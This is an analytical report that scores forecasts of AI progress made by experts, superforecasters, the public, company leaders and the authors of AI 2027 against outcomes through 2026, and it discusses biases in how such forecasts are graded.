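| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Spring 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Share of the group expecting AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | Spring 2026 | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
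| Chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 | May–June 2026 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public and the experts gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026, but their forecasts for the eight-hour milestone were seven years apart. The public seems to accept the current level of AI but expect slower growth from there. Superforecasters expected the fewest self-driving taxis but the earliest date for the eight-hour milestone, so they can't be placed on a single scale from cautious to bullish.

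The harm forecasts come from the ninth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It defines a major harm event as one caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The public puts the chance of such an event at about half the experts' figure, even though a smaller share of the public than of experts expects AI to be good for the country. Overall, the public expects AI to have smaller effects, both good and bad, than experts do.

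Experts and superforecasters still gave similar forecasts in the tenth wave, which asked about AI's benefits in June and July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that both groups expected American chatbot users to want about $450, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Most groups expected life satisfaction to stay nearly flat in either case.

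In its summaries of these later waves, the institute groups all experts together, so the best evidence on differences between professions is still from 2025.

### Policy researchers are not officials

In LEAP, policy researchers made much the same forecasts as computer scientists, so a lack of technical training doesn't seem to prevent people from reaching the typical technical view. This counts against a simple version of the common idea that AI is hard to govern because technical people see what is coming and policy people don't. Both groups pay attention to AI because following it is part of their work. Superforecasters, who spent twice as long as the experts on each survey, also ended up near the experts' forecasts.

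But the policy researchers on the panel are an unusual group. Their employers include Epoch AI, GovAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where people study AI full time. A minister or legislator may have a few hours a month for the subject. The institute deliberately recruited people whom policymakers would consult, so the panel can show what a well-chosen adviser would tell a minister, but not whether ministers seek that advice or believe it. Describing the views of officials themselves requires separate evidence.

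## Group forecasts scored against what happened

LEAP's experts and superforecasters agree on most questions, but they could all be wrong in the same direction. Since 2021, several contests have collected AI forecasts with fixed deadlines, and enough of those deadlines have passed to show how large the errors were and which groups were more accurate.

### The first contests

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. It ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems that the group had put together. The best AI system at the time scored 6.9% on it, and at least one person had told the group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

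The forecasters expected the record to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022. It reached 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. The score on the multiple-choice test MMLU was about 68%, against a forecast of 57.1% (*AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt, 2022). Both results were far above what the forecasters had thought likely. They were too optimistic about only one of the four benchmarks, a test of whether image classifiers can cope with pictures altered to fool them.

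The 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. A year later the record was 69.6%, so the timing alone doesn't explain why the forecast was too low.

The Hypermind forecasters were not especially careless. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could give, which made some results look more surprising than they were. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and an interest in AI, and set no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the top score on the MATH benchmark would be above 50% in 2026. The top score passed 50% in 2022.

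Some forecasters did much better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) shows that both results fell near the middle of his ranges. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again forecast far too low a score on MMLU.

Keeping up with AI news seems to have helped forecasters. In the XPT, which began that summer, the superforecasters' initial forecasts gave a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024, even though the model Minerva reached 50% at about the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt suspects that the AI experts did better partly because they had heard about Minerva in time.

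Inside information mattered too, but it did not always improve the forecasts. One participant in both contests commented on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public. Contests like these may therefore understate what insiders could predict, because some insiders are not free to share what they know.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

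The XPT ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on tests: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (which tests understanding of long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

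| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How bad these forecasts were depends on how closely the four results are related. If they were unrelated, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'. But if a single trend drove all four, the chance could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. That would still be a bad miss, but a sensible forecaster might make one like it once or twice in a career.

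Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Superforecasters made up for their errors on AI by doing better on other topics, such as climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress but the experts expected more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000.

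In these examples, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, whatever the technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. Expecting less change is a good habit for someone who forecasts many subjects, since most things change slowly, but a government that wants advice only on AI has less reason to value it.

Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, low enough to be in the bottom 3% of participants.

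The correlations between forecasters' accuracy over three years and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The institute had hoped these results would also show whom to believe about the distant future. If the accurate forecasters had shared a view about the risk of human extinction by 2100, that would have been a reason to take their view more seriously. More of the questions fall due next in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

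### Trend lines and medians

Individual XPT participants, including superforecasters, failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the recent trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. For example, someone could have built an excellent record by predicting every year since 1945 that no country would use a nuclear weapon in war, without knowing anything about nuclear weapons.

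Extending a trend in AI is harder than it sounds because the forecaster has to choose a scale. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 2% last year and is 4% this year. In four years it will be 12% if it rises in a straight line, or 64% if it keeps doubling every year. Todd, who scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, admits that he thought too much in straight lines. He writes that at low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

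The forecaster also has to decide where the trend starts, so two people who both follow the trend can arrive at very different numbers. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one.

The median of the XPT's forecasts did much better than the people who made them, by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend line. The gain comes from errors that cancel, which is easiest to see with the average. For Brier scores,

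average score of the individuals = score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

Suppose five people give an event chances of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores average 0.33, but their average forecast, 50%, gets a better 0.25. If they instead say 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%, their scores average 0.814, and their average forecast, 10%, scores 0.81. Combining the forecasts hardly helps in the second case because all five were far too low. A government can cheaply improve its forecasts by asking many people instead of one, but this won't correct a mistake they all share, and most of the XPT's participants made the same mistake on AI benchmarks.

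### A crowd that came closer

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest ran an open survey on what AI would do by the end of 2025, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question | Figure given at the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
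| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

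The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but based that on a score of 66.3%. The score was later corrected to 72.6%, which made the forecast almost 13 points too low.

The deadline was only about a year away, which made the task easier than the XPT's. The respondents also paid more attention to AI than most people do. They found the survey mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and 73% reported some professional or academic experience in the field. Half expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030.

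Their expectation of rapid progress doesn't seem to explain why they forecast well. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, and if anything were slightly less accurate. Following the field closely may have mattered more than expecting rapid progress, but the survey had too few respondents who did neither to separate the two effects properly.

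The respondents were also lucky that OpenAI announced its o3 model in December, while the survey was open. It scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median respondent before the announcement had expected a score below 24% by the end of 2025. The near-perfect forecast of 40% therefore owes a lot to people who answered after the announcement.

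The leaderboard also suggests that a few more weeks of news can help a forecaster as much as considerable skill. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project ranks 8th among the 138 people who forecast before o3 in the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but 41st overall. Of the 40 people ahead of him overall, 33 (83%) forecast after o3, although that group made up only 67% of all forecasters.

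Some of the errors came from outdated data. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, because it did not know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have put the forecast at 72% and halved the error. Many respondents also wrongly thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

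Outdated data explains less of the error in the revenue forecasts. The $4.7 billion baseline relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and Epoch AI puts the true total for December at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, well below the $30.4 billion that the companies reached.

Forecasts about AI's dangers were harder to score. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise to "high", and Epoch AI judged that it had. Nobody could score the question about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025.

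### LEAP's first results

Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but on several, AI has already passed or nearly reached the median forecast before the deadline.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by the end of 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | 14% in 2026 (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
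| Longest 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast is the clearest miss. Murphy and colleagues found that 23% of experts gave a median forecast of at least 90% by 2030, and *Introducing LEAP* reports that 6% of the public did. The public's median forecast was 50%. Todd, who was also on the panel, expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was right about how far the scores would rise, but they rose more than three years sooner than he expected.

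A change to the test complicates the comparison. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. A forecaster might reasonably have expected scores on the original test to stall well below 100% because some problems were faulty, and some of the rise since the update may come from the corrections. But a model can't score 94% on the corrected test without solving nearly all of it, so the experts clearly underestimated the models.

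The coding result is less reliable than it looks, because a difference of a few problems can make a forecast seem good or terrible. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of very difficult programming problems, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's newsletter pointed out that the set in use had only 15. When the panel made its forecasts, the best models had each solved one. The median expert's forecast of 14% amounts to two. GPT-5.2 then solved five (33%), and Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight.

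The panel's reasoning about the time horizon seems to have been sound, but its starting point went out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute told panelists that the record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. If horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, the pace Cotra had started from in January, the record would reach somewhat under four hours by the end of December. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5 were only slightly below that. But while the survey was still open, METR published a result of just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

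Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. He finds that company leaders were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. Experts also did better than superforecasters on the XPT's AI questions, but superforecasters were slightly ahead on the time horizon. The superforecasters' disadvantage may be shrinking as they start to follow AI.

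### One milestone across the groups

The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Several groups forecast when AI would solve another, which gives us a rare chance to compare their forecasts of nearly the same event.

In December 2024, ESPAI's researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a Millennium problem. Nine months later, the median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) was much more optimistic, giving a 10% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Those figures imply a 50% chance in the later 2030s. Part of the difference from ESPAI comes from the wording, since LEAP counted substantial help. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers to the experts'. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath,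 gave 7% by December 2027.

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, a year after the LEAP survey closed. Ten weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The Navier–Stokes solution alone settles the forecasts for 2027. The median expert's 10% has a Brier score of 0.81, Todd's 7% has a score of 0.86, and ESPAI's median was 28 years late.

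LEAP's short-term figures are close to what someone would get by ignoring AI. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year. If that rate held, the chance of at least one more solution within *t* years would be 1 − e^(−*t*/25), which is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The experts' median forecasts were 10% and 20%. Many of the experts who gave lower forecasts cited the slow record of human mathematicians. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the typical panelist expected AI to make little difference before 2030.

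In their written reasons, the optimistic panelists pointed to AI's gold medals at the Olympiad and its progress on FrontierMath. The sceptics answered that such problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon or a few days, whereas a Millennium problem needs new concepts and can take a whole career. Todd also expected a gap between the two kinds of problem. That was reasonable in 2025, but it was wrong, or at least the gap was small enough for AI to cross within a year.

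Some optimists also relied on a remark by the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might need a year or a year and a half. The remark was public, and the hard part was deciding whether to believe it. Sceptics mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. In June 2025 the Clay institute's president said that AI was still very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Another company solved the problem first, about 20 months after the DeepMind remark, but the panelists who took the remark seriously were closer to the truth.

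Some forecasts were low because of the prize rules rather than doubts about AI. The rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award, and many of the lower forecasters thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible. Someone who expected a proof in 2026 but an award in 2031 could have given a very low number. The delay explains less about the forecasts of ESPAI's researchers, whose date was almost three decades away.

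Some optimists had suggested that Navier–Stokes might suit AI because computers can explore it numerically, so the success there could have come from a lucky choice of problem. Their other example was the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. They did not name the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge's proof makes luck a less likely explanation.

### Was everyone too slow?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI. Much of the evidence supports this, but it is biased toward showing underestimates, because a forecast that AI will reach some level by 2030 can be proved too low as early as 2026 but can't be proved too high until 2030.

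Suppose a panel makes 40 forecasts for 2030 and is perfectly calibrated, so that AI ends up above the median on 20 of them and below it on the other 20. By late 2026, AI has already passed six of the medians, and the other 34 forecasts can't be scored until 2030. Anyone who checks only the forecasts with known results will find that all six were too low, and may conclude that the panel was bad at forecasting. All four LEAP results in the table above are known already only because AI passed the median early. The same is probably true of the XPT's most striking result, because participants were asked for the year in which AI would win Olympiad gold, and the question would still be open if AI had not won it.

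People also tend to check their forecasts when something surprises them. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra scored ten of her forecasts for the year five months early, after a run of news about AI proving theorems. The news seemed to have refuted her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but the outcome of that prediction turned out to be more ambiguous than she had assumed.

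The fairest tests give every question the same deadline, as the 2025 survey did. Its forecasts were too high on some questions and too low on others. Cotra's entry, which Planned Obsolescence published, was too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 appeared a week after she answered. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. She still came third out of more than 400 people.

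An older tournament on Metaculus had similar results. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019 and published an analysis in 2023, when 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Overall, the crowd was neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. It underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the questions had little to do with frontier AI, such as a series on the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the deadlines also fell before or soon after the release of ChatGPT.

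The surprises also overlap, since MATH, FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium problems all test mathematics. Epoch AI notes that scores on the 2025 survey's benchmarks tend to rise together. The timing of the misses is stronger evidence of a real bias than their number. Forecasts for mathematics were too low in 2022, at the Olympiad in 2025, and again in 2026, although the later forecasters had earlier misses to learn from. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected for his two main mistakes, and he reports that his forecasts improved.

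Forecasts outside mathematics and coding have a more mixed record. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected public concern about technology to grow about fivefold, but it grew by about half. People often conclude from results like these that AI does well on tests and disappoints in practice.

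Revenue doesn't fit that conclusion, because customers pay for practical use and the forecasts from both the 2025 survey and LEAP's superforecasters were too low. But $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of the American economy, so AI companies could beat every revenue forecast for another year or two before the effect stood out in national statistics. It was therefore easy to predict correctly that AI would have little visible effect on the economy in 2026, and having done so is little evidence that someone will be right about jobs and growth in 2030.

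## Forecasts by company leaders and scenario authors

Company leaders can see unpublished results, and they have mostly overestimated the pace of progress, while everyone else has mostly underestimated it. Todd finds that the leaders were slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took between six and 18. Several people keep public scorecards of such predictions and mark most of the predictions as failures.

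### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months", or by 10 September at the latest. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

He didn't say whose code he meant. The question was about jobs, so he was probably talking about programmers in general, and in that case he was far off. A study in *Science*, cited by Fortune (2026), estimated that AI wrote about 29% of American programmers' Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub.

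The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research interpreted Amodei's prediction charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone. Its *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) estimates that, seven months after the interview, AI was writing about half of the code that staff merged into the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company as a whole might have been close to 90% if the count included all single-use scripts. Amodei had told another interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but narrowed this to "many teams" when the interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code.

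Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share of merged code written by AI at more than 80% in May 2026. According to TechSpot, the company's finance chief has said "90%-plus" on a podcast. Depending on what counts as code, Anthropic either reached the milestone roughly on time or may still have been short of it eight months after the deadline.

Amodei's prediction looks better when compared with a forecast of no change. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. A forecast that the share would stay at 3% would have been about 47 points too low by October, while Amodei's was about 40 points too high. By May, the 3% forecast would have been off by almost 80 points, and Amodei's "essentially all" was off by less than 20.

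Redwood Research interprets the original forecast as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast but much better than the 0.81 for LEAP's median expert on the Millennium problems.

### Other dated predictions

| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Not met |
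| Sam Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly met, mainly in programming |
| Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, 2025: models work alone for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Met in early 2026 at a 50% success rate |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, July 2025: world-class AI mathematicians | July 2026 | Met by September 2026 at the latest |
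| OpenAI, 2025: AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 | 2026 and 2028 | The larger discoveries came in 2026 |

The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus compares two of Elon Musk's forecasts in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026). In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". On 31 August 2026, he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The two claims differ a little, but the first date was 20 months away when he gave it and the second was 16 months away, so the predicted event came only four months closer in 28 months.

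Altman's forecast is harder to grade because he said "may", and because companies can use agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) without changing much. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, thought agents were still far from reliable. Programming was the exception, and Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $500 million by September. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The figure is also a weak test of Altman's claim because Anthropic makes the agents.

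Schrittwieser, an insider but a researcher rather than a company leader, had the clearest success. He predicted that models would "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" by the middle of 2026. In the first months of that year, METR measured a 12-hour horizon at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, however, the record in May 2026 was still only about three hours.

Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, and recalls that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution 14 months after Schmidt spoke. If AI's earlier results had not already made it a world-class mathematician, his forecast came true two months late.

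OpenAI's forecast was too cautious. The company expected AI to make only very small discoveries in 2026, but its own system solved a Millennium problem that September.

### Late or wrong

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 predictions by September 2026. It marked four of those five as missed, including predictions by Amodei, Altman and Musk. The only correct prediction was of the 2025 gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The site credits that prediction to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades and does not run an AI company.

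Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* has a similar tally. Of 12 predictions about 2025, Taylor judged one correct and one partly correct. The correct one was Marcus's prediction that no single system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of the year. Just after the deadline for Amodei's prediction about code, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F.

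These graders check whether the event happened before the deadline, whereas Todd measures how long it took compared with the forecast. If a leader's predictions always came true after exactly twice the stated time, the graders would mark every one wrong, but by Todd's measure they would be perfectly reliable once the listener doubled the stated time.

The choice can reverse a comparison. In 2024 Aidan McLau, one of the people on Taylor's list, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. Taylor rightly marked this false. But OpenAI solved one less than nine months after the deadline. McLau therefore had a better idea of what was coming than LEAP's median expert, who a year later gave only a 10% chance by the end of 2027.

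Measured accuracy also depends on how partly correct forecasts are scored. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts two hits, five partials and three misses among its ten forecasts from 2025. Its score is 20% if only full hits count and 45% if a partial earns half a point. The report finds that its misses since 2018 have been more about timing than direction. For example, it predicted in 2023 that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this happened later.

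Both methods have a selection bias. The Ledger says it logs the "loudest" predictions, and Taylor points out that people who make striking claims about the near future tend to be those who expect the most from AI. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) has an even stronger bias, since it lists only predictions that have failed or are still open and so excludes any that leaders got right.

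Todd's measure is biased the other way, because a delay can be measured only once the event has happened. The Archive includes a 1958 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, so that delay can be measured. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. People still dispute whether any machine qualifies, so an average of known delays would leave that forecast out.

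Todd's measure is more useful for a government deciding whether to start preparing, since a forecast that is a year too early still gives more warning than one that is decades too late. But it is hard to apply to longer forecasts. In the same 2025 interview, Amodei expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or maybe four years, with 70% or 80% confidence. If leaders' predictions run up to 12 months late, the models would arrive between March 2027 and March 2030. If predictions take up to three times as long as stated, the range extends to March 2037. Forecasts with six-month deadlines can't show which rule is right, because both rules allow them up to 18 months.

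### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three others, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of 2027. Lifland ranked first on RAND's forecasting leaderboard. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI until mid-2024, but none of the five authors worked for an AI company when the scenario came out.

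Kokotajlo's reputation rests on a 2021 essay in which he anticipated chatbots, models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He wrote it before he had any inside access. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that OpenAI hired him a year later and that he could then speculate less freely in public. He published the promised sequel only after he left.

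*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* describes a method in which forecasters write down a detailed, concrete future, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecasters estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the story and adjust the remaining dates. This works because a story contains many small claims that can be checked early, whereas a date for AGI alone offers nothing to check until it arrives.

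The story roughly follows the path its authors thought most likely, or the mode of their forecasts. Their median dates for AGI were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035, according to a note by Kokotajlo and Lifland. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, and every later year less than that. The most likely year is 2027, although the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance it will be later. Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would probably arrive in 2027, which most of the authors did not believe. The authors have revised their dates several times since.

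When the authors first graded the scenario, in early 2026, they estimated that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, weighting each category of prediction equally. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of those are about computing power, which the authors thought a poorer guide to AI's abilities. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from the autumn of 2025, had put events only about a month behind the scenario after six months, or roughly 83% of its pace.

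Todd reports the authors' later estimate of 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed six months away takes about seven to nine months. That is better than the six to 18 months he allows for company leaders. The comparison is loose, because their estimate averages many quantities and his range is a rule of thumb.

The average also hides errors in both directions. The scenario projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for its leading company in September 2026, but Anthropic's was around $65 billion, about 70% higher. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors say the gap was no more than two months at the end of 2025. It correctly predicted that agents in 2025 would be impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and slow to be widely adopted. Its main claim, that automated research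 will lead to superintelligence within about a year, is about 2027, so it can't be checked yet.

### Information, money and selection

If private information helps leaders make forecasts, it should help most with near-term events inside their own companies. Amodei's prediction about code fits this. Outsiders could not see how quickly Anthropic's engineers were adopting Claude Code, and few would have guessed that its share would rise from a few percent to half in about eight months.

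Leaders also have some control over such outcomes, so a chief executive's prediction about what employees will do is partly a plan. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's staff may use AI as much as possible to learn how to use it, which would raise the share of AI-written code without making anyone much more productive.

Other cases suggest that inside access adds little. OpenAI did not foresee its own mathematical results less than two years before achieving them. Marcus quotes Altman as saying in September 2026 that a year earlier he had not thought the industry was on a short path to superintelligence, though Marcus doubts this because Altman was making grand claims for GPT-5 at the time. Schrittwieser's successful forecast did not require inside information either. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Ten months later, the record would be about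 six hours if horizons doubled every seven months, as they once had, and about 13 hours if they doubled every four months, the recent pace according to Anthropic. Schrittwieser's forecast of eight hours lies between the two.

Leaders also profit when people believe AI is about to improve. In Fortune (2025), sceptical researchers dismissed the companies' claims as marketing that helps justify huge investments. Marcus makes the same charge against Musk, writing that Musk's errors always favour his share prices. Nolan (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released its figures on AI-written code while it was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion.

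Commercial interest probably explains Amodei's later claim of "absolutely true" better than it explains his original forecast. By then he had a reason to defend his record, and he could have checked the number. Commercial interest does not explain why OpenAI promised the public only very small discoveries. Redwood Research concludes that people should give little weight to Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks but can trust Anthropic's precise claims in formal documents, where more people check them. Anthropic's written account of its coding is more careful than its executives' interviews.

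Selection could make company leaders optimistic even if they are honest and have no secret information. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, told Fortune that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to go and work for the companies that use them. Success then selects for optimism again, because people who bet against models improving with more computation and data do not run frontier AI companies today. Amodei, by his own account, was among the first to recognize that trend, in 2019 and 2020, and he went on to found Anthropic.

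In such a group, a forecaster who was only lucky can seem to have had foresight. If 64 people each answer six yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all six right. The field's early leaders were as close to the work as anyone could be, but in 1965 Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. If progress had been slow again after 2019, Amodei's optimistic forecasts might have been listed in the Archive with Simon's.

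In a good test, employees and outsiders would answer the same questions on the same day, and their answers would stay sealed until the outcomes were known. If private information matters, employees should be more accurate than outsiders about the next few months at their own company, and their advantage should shrink for other companies or later years. Comparing leaders' sealed forecasts with their public ones would show the effect of commercial interest, since a secret forecast can't attract investors. To avoid selection bias, the organizers would have to enrol everyone before the forecast events and keep scoring those who left the industry or turned out to be wrong.

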